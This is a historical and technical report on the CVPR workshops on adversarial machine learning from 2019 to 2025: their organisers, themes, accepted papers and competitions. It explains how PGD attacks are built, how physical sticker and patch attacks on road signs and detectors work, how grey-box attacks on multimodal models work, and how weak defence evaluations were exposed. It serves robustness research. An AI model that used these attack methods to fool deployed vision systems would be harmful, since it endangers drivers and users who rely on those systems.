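# The CVPR workshops on adversarial machine learning, 2019 to 2025

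## The workshops year by year: titles, organisers and programmes

The CVPR workshops on adversarial machine learning cover inputs designed to make computer-vision models fail. They have taken place every June since the first in 2019. CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, is among the largest conferences in its field. In 2019 it received 5,165 submissions, then a record, and accepted about a quarter of them. Dozens of workshops run around the main conference, each with a narrower subject and its own speakers, reviewers and call for papers, which lists the topics the organisers want.

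Workshop organisers have to compete for a slot. In its call for 2020 proposals, CVPR (2019) warned that applications were rising fast and that it could accept only a limited number, and it asked applicants to argue in detail for the relevance of their topic. The conference supplies rooms, handles registration and distributes the proceedings for the workshops it accepts.

CVPR had held a workshop on privacy and security since 2017, but much of it concerned how people could use working vision systems against each other, such as by reading keypresses on a phone from metres away. The new workshop in 2019 was about making the vision system itself make mistakes.

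### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still read it correctly. In the best-known example, which lecturers at the University of Washington show students, a model labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the model labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

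The noise looks random and isn't. Finding it is an optimisation problem, and stating the problem requires a threat model: the assumptions about what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In the textbook case the attacker knows the model's internal parameters (a white-box attack), may change any pixel by a little, and wants any wrong answer at all. "A little" gets a number, ε, the perturbation budget. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the change, f for the model and L for the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. The attacker then looks for

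$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every colour value } i.$$

Training adjusts the model to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while the attacker adjusts an image to raise the loss with the model held fixed.

A common budget in research is ε = 8/255. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so attackers climb towards it in small steps. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the loss goes up):

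1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, say 2 levels, in that direction.
4. Pull back ("project") any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original or left the range from 0 to 255.
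5. Return to step 2, and stop after a few dozen rounds.

A colour value of 120 whose gradient stays positive rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128 in four steps. The fifth step would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays.

An attack like PGD can prove that a model is vulnerable by finding an input within the budget that the model gets wrong, but finding none doesn't prove the model is robust, because a better search might still succeed.

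The budget is also a poor fit for some attacks, such as physical ones, which target real objects or sensors instead of digital files, for instance with stickers on a road sign. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged, and it has to keep working as the car approaches and the light changes. The workshop's founders had physical attacks very much in mind.

### The editions from 2019 to 2025

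| Year | Date and place | Title | Invited talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 June, Long Beach | Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems | no record |
| 2020 | 19 June, online (planned for Seattle) | Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision | 9 |
| 2021 | 19 June, online | Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems and Online Challenges | 7 |
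| 2022 | 19 June, New Orleans | The Art of Robustness: Devil and Angel in Adversarial Machine Learning | 10 |
| 2023 | June, Vancouver | The 3rd Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision: Art of Robustness | 10 |
| 2024 | June, Seattle | The 4th Workshop (same name): Robustness of Foundation Models | 8 |
| 2025 | 12 June, Nashville | The 5th Workshop (same name): Foundation Models + X | 6, and one slot open |

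Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was the contact for the 2019 workshop. CVPR's website listed the organisers as Bo Li, Li Erran Li, Friedland, Dawn Song, David Forsyth and Ramin Zabih (CVPR, 2019). CVPR's printed guide lists Chaowei Xiao instead of Friedland. The guide is probably the later version, because the web list went up before the rooms were final. Neither list names the speakers, nor does the call for papers, and no other record of them has turned up.

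A second group joined in 2020. The contacts that year were Cihang Xie, a doctoral student of Alan Yuille at Johns Hopkins University, and Xinyun Chen, a student in Song's department at Berkeley. CVPR's *Workshops Schedule* (2020) lists ten organisers: Song, Xie, Yuille, Chen, Bo Li, Song Bai, Kaiming He, Fei-Fei Li, Luc Van Gool and Philip Torr. The first four also organised the first numbered edition in 2023, but the two groups were already working together in 2020, so if there were ever two separate series, they lasted only one edition.

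The 2020 programme is the only one with a full set of talk titles, and they cover a wide range of topics. Earlence Fernandes spoke on physical attacks on object detectors, and Yuille on defending against "random occluder attacks", in which something blocks part of the view. Laurens van der Maaten's talk was titled "Adversarial Robustness: The End of the Early Years". Four of the nine titles mention neither attacks nor defences. Thomas Dietterich, for example, talked about where to set the alarm threshold in anomaly detection. Aleksander Madry of MIT, whose group made PGD the standard test of a defence, asked what models learn. He spoke again in 2022 and 2023.

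In 2021 the organisers returned to the 2019 title, and Xie and Yuille were no longer among them. The faculty organisers of CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021) were Song and Bo Li, with Jun Zhu and Hang Su of Tsinghua University and Hui Xue and Yuan He of the Alibaba Group. They added a two-track competition, which is why the title also includes "Online Challenges". The overlap in reviewers suggests that the two groups had not parted again, despite the change in organisers. Eight of the 24 people on the 2021 programme committee had served on the 2020 one, and another six had presented papers at the 2020 workshop. Xinyun Chen stayed on as a student organiser.

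The speakers in 2021 included Nicolas Papernot, Zico Kolter and Lujo Bauer, who all work on the security of machine learning. Su (2021) announced eight speakers in March in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, but three of them (Lihi Zelnik, Alina Oprea and Trevor Darrell) are not on the June schedule.

The larger change of organisers came in 2022. The only organiser on record that year is the contact person at CVPR (2022), Aishan Liu of Beihang University in Beijing, who had not helped organise the earlier editions. Bo Li, Yuille and Xie, who represented both earlier organising groups, gave invited talks at the ArtofRobust Workshop (2022), as did Nicholas Carlini of Google, who is known for breaking published defences.

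By 2023, earlier guest speakers had joined the organising committee. *The 3rd Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*, held at CVPR that year, had 14 organisers. Aishan Liu was listed first, with Song, Xie, Yuille, Chen and Torr further down the list. Three of the 14 worked at Beihang. Bo Li was not an organiser but spoke again, and six of the ten speakers at the 2023 ArtofRobust Workshop had also spoken the year before.

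Aishan Liu is again the only organiser on record for CVPR's *The 4th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2024). Its eight speakers included Bo Li, Kolter, Florian Tramèr and Tom Goldstein. In 2025 Tianyuan Zhang, also of Beihang, was listed first among the 14 organisers of CVPR's *The 5th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*. Eight of them had also been organisers in 2023, including Aishan Liu, Song, Yuille and Chen. Xie, previously an organiser, was now a speaker.

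So "merger" is perhaps the wrong word. Song is on every surviving full list of organisers (2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025), and Chen is on every one from 2020. The other organisers changed, and a third group, at Beihang, led the workshops from 2022.

The event also got shorter. In 2022 and 2023 there were ten invited talks of half an hour each. The 2025 schedule, for the workshop in Nashville (dblp, *CVPR 2025*, 2025), ends at lunch. It lists six named speakers with 20 minutes each and a seventh slot, with no speaker yet, that overlaps with the start of the poster session.

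### Why the third edition was the fifth

The numbers in the later titles do not match this history. The 2023 edition was officially the third, but four had come before it, so the organisers' count must leave out two of them. No official source identifies which two, so the explanation that follows is inference.

The 2022 workshop is almost certainly one of the two editions counted, since it shares its motto, lead organiser and most of its speakers with 2023. The other looks most likely to be 2020. Its title, "Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision", differs from the numbered name by one preposition, and five of its ten organisers returned in 2023, compared with two from 2021 and only Song from 2019.

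The count may instead start in 2021, which would make three consecutive years, each with a competition. A little outside evidence comes from *Related Workshops*, a reading list for a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, which includes the CVPR editions of 2020 and 2021 but not those of 2019 or 2022. But other people compiled that list for another purpose, and because it omits 2022, it is a poor guide to what Aishan Liu's team meant. Under either reading, the "fifth" workshop, in 2025, was the seventh held since 2019.

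### What the organisers asked for

The calls for papers show how the workshops' stated subject changed. In 2019 the organisers started from self-driving cars. The topics in CVPR's *AdvMLCV2019* (2019) include attacks on 3D object detection, robust 3D models and experiments on point clouds, the sets of points that a laser scanner measures around a vehicle. These topics were close to the work of Bo Li's own group. Li had two papers on 3D attacks at the main conference that year, and by August the Science Museum in London was displaying a stop sign from the group's work on physical attacks.

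The 2021 organisers reused most of the 2019 text. They moved real-world attacks to the top of the list, added certified robustness (robustness proved mathematically for a given perturbation budget), and listed large-scale image retrieval alongside driving. They also kept, in nearly the same words, the hope of reaching a consensus on a rigorous framework for the subject.

The 2020 call did not mention self-driving cars. Xie, Chen and their colleagues instead presented adversarial examples as evidence about vision. If a change that no person would notice flips a model's answer, the model must be relying on something that people do not use, and attacks can help identify it. The organisers wanted papers that used attacks to diagnose the limits of vision models, as well as papers on defence.

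The "devil and angel" of 2022 extended this idea. The devil is an attack that breaks a deployed system, and the angel is the same technique put to good use. In 2023 the organisers gave examples of good uses: finding a model's blind spots, evaluating its safety and protecting private data. In the last of these, a person attacks an unwelcome model by slightly altering a photograph before posting it, so that the software cannot exploit it. The organisers wrote that covering both sides set their workshop apart from previous ones. That seems overstated, since the 2020 call already presented attacks as a tool for improving models.

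The call first included foundation models in 2024, when it invited work on their robustness and on benchmarks to measure it (CVPR, 2024). These are large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks, so a weakness in one can carry over to everything built on it. The 2025 call narrowed the topic to foundation models for particular domains, the "X" of the title, and gave autonomous driving and medicine as examples (CVPR, 2025). Driving thus returned after a gap of four years, but as one use of a large model rather than as the starting point. The 2026 title, in CVPR's *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2026), is "Safety of Vision-Language Agents", which refers to systems that act on what they see and are built on models that take in images and text together.

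Judging by its calls for papers, the series moved from cars to foundation models to agents in seven years. The calls are limited evidence of that shift, because they show what the organisers intended, or at least what they wanted to be seen to intend. The organisers had an interest in choosing fashionable themes, since they were competing on relevance for a limited number of slots. In 2024 the conference itself listed the workshop under a "Track on Foundation Models".

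The themes changed more than the lists of topics. Five of the six topics in the 2025 call are worded exactly as in 2024, and four of those five date back to 2022, with small edits at most. The lists for 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025 included a note that other topics were welcome.

The papers also did not always match the themes. The 2022 programme included an abstract on the robustness of CLIP, an early foundation model that matches images to text, two years before foundation models appeared in the workshop's title. The 2026 edition, on vision-language agents, includes a paper on using shadows to fool a system that reads traffic signs.

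## What the accepted papers tested, from road signs to vision-language models

The accepted papers are better evidence of what researchers worked on than the calls for papers, which show what the organisers wanted. Physical attacks were always a minority of the accepted papers and still appeared in 2026, so the papers don't show a simple shift from physical attacks to foundation models.

### Counting the papers

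The workshop sites list 24 accepted papers for CVPR 2020, 21 for CVPR 2021, 24 for the 2022 ArtofRobust Workshop, 14 for CVPR 2024 and 10 for *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* at CVPR 2026. For CVPR 2023 and 2025, the count below uses the published proceedings, which probably omit some papers. No list of the 2019 papers has turned up.

This section groups papers by the subjects mentioned in their titles. A paper counts as "physical or sensor" if its title mentions the real world, a physical object such as a traffic sign, or a sensor such as LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars. It counts under "foundation models" if its title mentions a foundation model, a language model, a model that handles both images and text, or prompts or agents used with such models. The rest are "other", and mostly cover attacks on ordinary image classifiers and ways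 to defend them.

| Year | Papers | Physical or sensor | Foundation models | Other | In the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| 2021 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2022 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 15 |
| 2023 | 13 or more | 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 2024 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 or more | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 2026 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A paper on driving doesn't automatically count as physical here, because an attacker can add purely digital noise to a driving system. Counting every title on driving, drones or aerial images as physical would add four papers, all from 2023 to 2025. The single 2024 paper counted as physical is included only because its title contains "Real-World Adversarial Attacks".

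The shift to foundation models came late and suddenly. The workshops accepted one paper on them in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023, then six in 2024, when the organisers made foundation models the theme. These papers displaced those in the "other" column, which fell from 20 of 24 papers in 2020 to none of 10 in 2026. The share of physical and sensor papers changed little, from a sixth in 2020 to a fifth in 2026.

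The 2021 papers matched the workshop's name least well. Although the name included "Real-World", the organisers accepted no paper whose title mentions a physical object or a sensor. A shortage of research can't be the reason, because Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) found 69 papers on physical attacks for *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*. They distinguish physical attacks from digital ones by the gap between making an attack and using it, because a printed pattern has to survive the printer, the camera and the weather. Perhaps researchers who had done that extra work preferred to publish somewhere more prominent.

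The numbers are also so small that one laboratory can create a trend. Three of the four physical papers in 2020 had authors at the University of Michigan. Pedram MohajerAnsari, Amir Salarpour and Mert Pesé co-wrote all three traffic-sign papers of 2025 and 2026, which all study attacks with shadows. Without their work, the programmes for those two years would have had no papers on traffic signs.

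### What the proceedings leave out

The archival proceedings, the permanent published volumes, leave out a good part of this work. The 2019 workshop is very unlikely to have had any papers in them, because its submission deadline was 20 May (CVPR, 2019), after final papers were due. CVPR's *Instructions for Workshop Organizers* (2019) asked for final papers by 19 April, or by 17 May for workshops that chose to appear only on the conference's open-access site.

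In 2021 the organisers' policy was to keep all accepted papers out of the official proceedings. The volumes for other years include only some of the papers. The 2020 volume, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision*, contains half of that year's papers and only one of the four physical ones. The 2022 volume, *The Art of Robustness*, contains 15 of the 16 long papers and none of the eight extended abstracts. The missing long paper is the one on weak evaluations described below, which bears more on the other papers' results than anything else in the series.

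The gaps in the proceedings also bias the count of foundation-model papers. Three papers are missing from the 2024 CVPR volume and three from the 2026 volume, and all six are about foundation models or agents. Two of the missing 2026 papers had won distinguished-paper awards. Authors with strong results on a popular subject were probably saving them for a larger venue. The 2025 row is based only on the proceedings, so its two foundation-model papers are probably an undercount. Using only the proceedings for all three years, foundation-model papers make up 3 of 11 in 2024, 2 of 9 in 2025 and 5 of 7 in 2026.

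### The stop sign

The field's best-known physical experiment predates the workshops, and two of the 2019 organisers, Bo Li and Dawn Song, took part in it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign to make a sign-recognition model classify it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign.

The researchers had to find one pattern that works from many viewpoints. They photographed signs at different distances and angles, artificially varied the brightness and position, and searched for a pattern that lowered the average loss for the wrong label across all the images. They confined the pattern to patches that could pass for graffiti and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The attack was white-box, against a model they had trained themselves on 17 kinds of American road sign.

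They first tested the stickered sign from a standstill, at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet, and the model read it as a speed limit every time. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and took every tenth frame of the video. The model gave the attackers' chosen label in 84.8% of those frames. A second model, trained mostly on German signs, made the intended error in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. Both models had read the clean sign correctly in the corresponding frames, so the stickers caused the errors.

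Both a car and its attacker would face a harder task than in these tests, though. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the rate of the intended error fell to 70% for the first model and 60% for the second. The models were also classifiers, which label a picture of a sign, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared within months as a reply, using data that Eykholt's team had shared. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the reply tested leading detectors of the time and the stickers failed to fool them. Eykholt's team responded with an improved version that fooled a detector called YOLO.

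### The vase and the blank piece of paper

Neither side of that exchange settled how to measure a physical attack. The usual measure is the share of video frames in which the attack works, which depends heavily on the scene. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) set out to measure the scene's effect in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, which the workshop accepted in 2020.

The researchers placed a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas and tried to hide it from YOLOv2, a later version of the same detector, with printed patches two inches square. They varied the distance from the vase to the Plexiglas (five settings from 1 to 20 inches), the position of the vase and patch relative to each other (two settings) and the light bulb (halogen or LED), which gave 20 conditions of 500 frames each. They tested three patches trained to hide a vase. As controls, they also recorded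 the vase with no patch and with a plain white square of office paper.

Their score for a patch P is the average drop in detection rate across the conditions:

$$S(P)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{e}\frac{f_{\text{none},e}-f_{P,e}}{500}$$

Here f is the number of detections in condition e, counted once without the patch and once with it. A patch scores 1 if it hides a vase that would otherwise always be detected, and below 0 if it makes the vase easier to detect. The top three trained patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135, and the white paper scored 0.241.

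One of the three attacks therefore did worse than a blank piece of paper. Even for the best patch, plain paper would have achieved almost half of the effect by blocking the view of the vase, which leaves about 0.30 for the trained pattern. The detector was also unreliable. With nothing in front of the vase, it made only about 78% as many detections as there were frames, so even a perfect patch could score no more than 0.78. At 1 inch under the LED bulb, it missed the bare vase in all 500 frames but detected it in all 500 with the white paper in place.

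Small changes in the scene affected the results so much that a test under only one condition could have made the attack look perfect or useless. With the vase centred 5 inches behind the Plexiglas under the halogen bulb, the detector found it in 20 of 500 frames despite the best patch. Switching to the LED raised that to all 500. At 15 inches under the LED, moving the vase off-centre raised the count from 0 to 479.

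The experiment used only one vase and one detector, at distances of inches, and at the longer distances the patch may simply have covered most of the vase. In one condition the detector found the vase twice in nearly every frame and the score counted both, which is unfair to the second patch (its score would otherwise be about 0.47). The controls matter more than these weaknesses. Eykholt and colleagues compared their stickered signs with clean signs, not with signs carrying arbitrary stickers, so their percentages can't be split in the same way between the effect of the attack's design and the effect of having any sticker at all. This matters less for a targeted attack, since random stickers would rarely produce the same chosen wrong label repeatedly.

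### Memes, and models made from public parts

Ivan Evtimov, joint lead author on the stop-sign study, had a paper at the 2021 workshop. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) attacked models that classify memes as hateful or not. Such a model has to combine the picture with the caption, since each may be harmless alone. Most of the team worked at Facebook, which had an obvious interest in the results. The paper won one of the workshop's distinguished-paper awards.

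These models were far smaller than what people now call foundation models, but their developers had also built them partly from components that anyone could download. The researchers therefore studied "grey-box" attackers, who know more about the system than black-box attackers but less than white-box ones. For each kind of attacker, they measured how many memes a model classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it.

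| What the attacker has | Correct answers flipped by changing the image |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 98% |
| The public image component only | 45% |
| The training data, to train a substitute model | 44% |
| Only unrelated public vision models | 12–17% |
| Nothing (random noise of the same size) | 5–8% |

The random-noise row serves as a control, as the white paper did, and it shows that most of the effect comes from the design of the perturbation. The second row has the broadest implications. An attacker with no access to the meme model, only to the freely available component inside it, did as well as one who had the training data. This worked only where the developers had used the component without retraining it.

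Altering the caption with typos, emojis or unusual characters flipped at most 25–30% of correct answers. Altering both the image and the caption reduced accuracy more than altering either alone. Attackers with access only to the training data flipped 73% of one model's correct answers and 67% of another's this way.

The memes were hard for the models even without an attacker, which weakens the figures somewhat. The models answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 60–70% of the time, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which are presumably easy to flip. The heaviest caption changes also garbled the text so much that a person might have struggled to read it, in which case the altered meme isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

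In 2024, papers tested foundation models. "Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model", in that year's CVPR proceedings, tested a general-purpose model for outlining objects in images. Song co-wrote "Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models: A Pilot Study" for the same workshop; "zero-shot" refers to tasks for which a model has had no specific training. In 2025, Cihang Xie and colleagues returned to sensors with "Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems", which examined driving systems that combine cameras with LiDAR. Three of the nine titles that year concern driving, and two concern foundation models.

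### When the attack is too weak

These papers are all about attacks. Papers about defences face a harder problem, because a defence looks robust if it is tested with a weak attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and the evaluation to its proof. At the time, a critic who doubted a defence had to break it, which is like having to disprove a theorem when it would be enough to point out an error in its proof.

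Their alternative is to test the attack. They plant an adversarial example in the defended model and check whether the attack can find it. If it can't, its failure against the original model means little. For each test image x and perturbation budget ε, the test works like this:

1. Draw random altered copies of x in two groups. "Inner" copies lie well within the budget, at a distance below ξε for some ξ smaller than 1. "Boundary" copies lie at distance exactly ε.
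2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart, with x itself among the inner copies.
3. Check that the new layer sorts every copy correctly, and skip the image if it doesn't. Every boundary copy is now, by construction, an adversarial example for x: it is within the budget and gets a different label.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

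The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Defences often work, sometimes by accident, by making the gradients useless to an attacker. The modified network keeps most of the original so that this obstacle remains, and an attack that can't get past it fails the test. The researchers also make about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries. If guessing does nearly as well, the planted examples were too easy to find, and a pass is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

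They applied the test to 13 defences from peer-reviewed papers, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, so these results matched what was known. The other two had not yet been broken.

One defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack used to measure this found the planted example only 4% of the time, a score of 0.04. Because the score was so low, the researchers checked the code and found that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20, its score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other defence, a detector meant to recognise and reject adversarial images, had a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The original attack had ignored the detector. An attack that took it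 into account scored 0.99 on the test and brought robust accuracy below 12%.

The test caught bad evaluations in 11 of 13 published defences. The researchers chose mostly defences that others had already broken, so the figure measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. In one of the two it missed, the attack worked but its users had run it with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes, which the test can't detect. In the other, the test was too easy, because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In four cases, a stronger attack broke the defence but still failed the test. Failing the test is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but a defence that passes may still not be robust.

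### Which of the numbers to trust

The work of Zimmermann and colleagues is a reason to read the attack success rates in the workshops' papers as minimums and the robust accuracies as maximums, since a better attack can only raise the first and lower the second. This holds for attack rates at least under the conditions tested, which for physical attacks include the lighting, as the vase showed. Robust accuracy for the defence by Sarkar and colleagues fell from 60% to almost zero under a better attack.

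Evtimov and colleagues found image attacks stronger than caption attacks, but they used a powerful gradient method on the images and mostly character-level edits on the captions, so the difference may be due more to the attacks than to the models. The same doubt applies to any ranking of models by robustness, such as the 2021 workshop's comparison of transformers with older image networks, unless someone has checked that the attack suits each model equally well.

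Much of the "other" column consists of defences and training methods, so the doubt applies most to that column. It doesn't apply to papers on certified robustness, since a mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on any particular attack, but there were only a handful of those. The organisers seem to have recognised the problem in 2022, when two of the four papers they chose for oral presentation were about unreliable evaluation. The problem remains with larger models. The 2026 programme at CVPR included at least two defences for models that link images and text, one of them a distinguished paper. The 2022 test was built for classifiers with a simple last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues expected researchers proposing other kinds of defence to design their own tests.

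## What the competitions attached to the workshops measured

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attack that tests it, which can produce weak evaluations like those Zimmermann and colleagues exposed. A competition instead offers outsiders prize money to break the model. The CVPR organisers gave a similar reason for the workshop's first recorded competition, in 2021. They wrote that stronger attacks had broken so many defences that it was very hard to judge the rest.

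The competition format predated the workshops. Google Brain ran a contest of attacks and defences in 2017 at the machine-learning conference NIPS, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Four of their co-authors, Xie, Yuille, Zhu and Yinpeng Dong, were later among the organisers of the CVPR workshops. In the next NIPS contest, the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), entrants' models and attacks competed continuously, so that each side could adapt to the other. Its organisers argued in a chapter also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that most attacks fail because of trivial side effects, so the real test of a model, as in cryptography, is an attack designed specifically against it.

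The CVPR organisers separated the two sides. Entrants attacked models in 2021 and 2026, and built them in 2022 and 2023.

| Contest | Task | Teams | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Track I | Attack defended image classifiers | over 1,600 | 51.104 out of 100 |
| 2021, Track II | Alter photographs to fool unseen classifiers | about 100 | 2,210 out of 5,000 |
| 2022 | Build a robust classifier | no record | no record |
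| 2023 | Build a robust model | at least 10 | no record |
| 2026 | Mislead models that answer questions about driving | 54 | 76.63 out of 100 |

The schedules for 2024 and 2025 each include a 20-minute challenge session but don't name the task.

### 2021, Track I: attacking defended models

Hang Su's call for entrants advertised $100,000 for the 2021 challenges. Tsinghua University and Alibaba did most of the work of running them. Track I ran on ARES, Tsinghua's software for testing robustness, and Alibaba's TianChi platform hosted both tracks. *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, by an entrant called c0ldstudy, names Tsinghua and the University of Illinois as the organisers of Track I. But *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) credits Tsinghua and Alibaba, and neither track's report has an author from Illinois. Illinois was probably involved in the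 workshop as a whole, through Bo Li.

Entrants in Track I submitted an attack program, which the organisers ran against 15 models. Thirteen classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and two classified ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. All 15 had been trained on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. Dong and colleagues chose this defence because it was the strongest known, kept the models' gradients usable and added no randomness to their predictions.

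The attacks were white-box, but a program could use only the model's raw score for each category and the gradients it computed from those scores. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each program had to average fewer than 100 gradient calculations and 200 predictions per image, and finish attacking all the models within three hours on one graphics processor.

The best 100 teams went on to a second stage against 15 models that the organisers kept secret. The best 20 of those reached a final against the same secret models, with 20,000 images instead of 2,000. The score was the percentage of images that a model got wrong after the attack, averaged over the 15 models.

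Over 1,600 teams took part. The winning team, "green hand", scored 51.104 and the sixth-placed team 50.887. Under the best attack, the models therefore classified 48.9% of the images correctly on average, which is an upper limit on their average robust accuracy at these budgets.

The contest did lower the limit, though mostly with known methods. The fourth-placed team, BorderLine, published a breakdown of its first-stage score:

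| Attack | First-stage score |
|---|---|
| PGD alone | 46.18 |
| PGD from more varied starting points (a published method) | 51.76 |
| The same, with two more published techniques | 52.23 |
| The same, with BorderLine's own way of choosing starting points | 52.40 |

PGD alone would have given an average robust accuracy of 53.8%, about six points too high. One previously published method accounts for most of the difference, and BorderLine's own idea added 0.17 points.

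The top six teams finished within 0.22 points of each other, but this does not show that the models had no weaknesses left to find. Most of the teams built on the same published method for choosing starting points, so they may have missed the same weaknesses, and all of them worked under the same limit on computing. The third-placed team, S3L, found that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% nearly impossible, so the remaining 10% decided the ranking. Because the limit on gradient calculations was an average, a team could abandon the hard images early and use the saved calculations on that 10%. S3L first attacked each image with a larger perturbation budget than the rules allowed, such as double, and dropped any image that survived. The winners dropped images on which the loss stayed low. Many of the images counted as robust in the final scores had therefore been attacked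 only briefly.

The score also counts images that a model would have got wrong anyway, so a program that changed nothing would still have earned some points.

Other work from the same period suggests how much a standard attack can miss. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao et al., 2021) describes a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts and tailors them to each of 23 defences. For ten of the defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the leading general-purpose tool at the time.

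### 2021, Track II: human judges

The second track dropped the perturbation budget. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) argued that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible, as long as a person can still tell what the picture shows. Entrants altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they could not inspect, so they had to use transfer attacks, building adversarial examples on their own models in the hope that these would also fool the target.

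The organisers used three classifiers in the first stage and replaced them with three larger ones in the second. Software scored both stages by multiplying an attack's success rate by two measures of how natural the altered images were and how close to the originals. In the final, the organisers ran each remaining team's attack on 5,000 private images, and people marked the images that had fooled the target. Five people voted on whether a picture still had the same meaning, and if the majority said no, it scored nothing. Five people also graded its quality, and their average grade, divided by five, was its score. A perfect attack would have scored 5,000. (Chen and colleagues number the grades from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, but the scoring only makes sense the other way round.)

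The attack by the fifth-placed team, fangzheng00, succeeded on 3,919 of the 5,000 images (78.38%). The grades for those images averaged 2.3 out of 5 and added up to 9,026.2, and dividing that total by five gives the final score of 1,805. The fourth-placed team, Advers, succeeded on 855 more images, 4,774 in all, but its average grade was only 1.9, so it finished 11 points ahead. The winner, AdvRandom, succeeded on about 3,880 images with an average grade of 2.85, for a score of 2,210.

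The human judges' assessments differed from the machine scores. GoodAdv had the fourth-best machine score of the top five teams in the second stage, but the judges' marks put it second. (Two of its five members also co-authored the organisers' report on Track I.) Even the winner's average was below the middle grade, which Chen and colleagues describe as "so so". Some of the images that fooled the classifiers may therefore have been hard for people to recognise too, in which case they may not count as adversarial examples.

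The contest also produced fewer new kinds of attack than the organisers wanted. At least three of the top five teams, including the winner, limited how much each pixel could change, as in an ordinary attack with a perturbation budget. Advers tried many methods in the first stage and chose this one because the software gave it a higher score.

### 2022 and 2023: building robust models

In 2022 the entrants switched to defense. For OpenI's *CVPR 2022 ART OF ROBUSTNESS WORKSHOP Model Defense Challenge*, they had to build models robust to "noises", a word that could cover both deliberate attacks and ordinary image corruption. One team, WindPassStreet, described its robust model as an entry for "Track1", so there was presumably at least one more track, but no description of it was found.

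Another entry shows why defence contests are hard to score. *Gradient Concealment* (2022), which its team entered in the workshop's Robust Classification Challenge, adds a layer to a finished network without further training. The layer hides the direction in which an attacker should change the image, and it raised accuracy under attack by up to 63.41% compared with undefended networks. The adversarial examples still exist, however, so the layer would help against attacks that follow the entered model's gradients but much less against adversarial images that the organisers had prepared on other models. How much a defence leaderboard shows therefore depends on the attacks used, and the organisers' attacks for 2022 are not on record.

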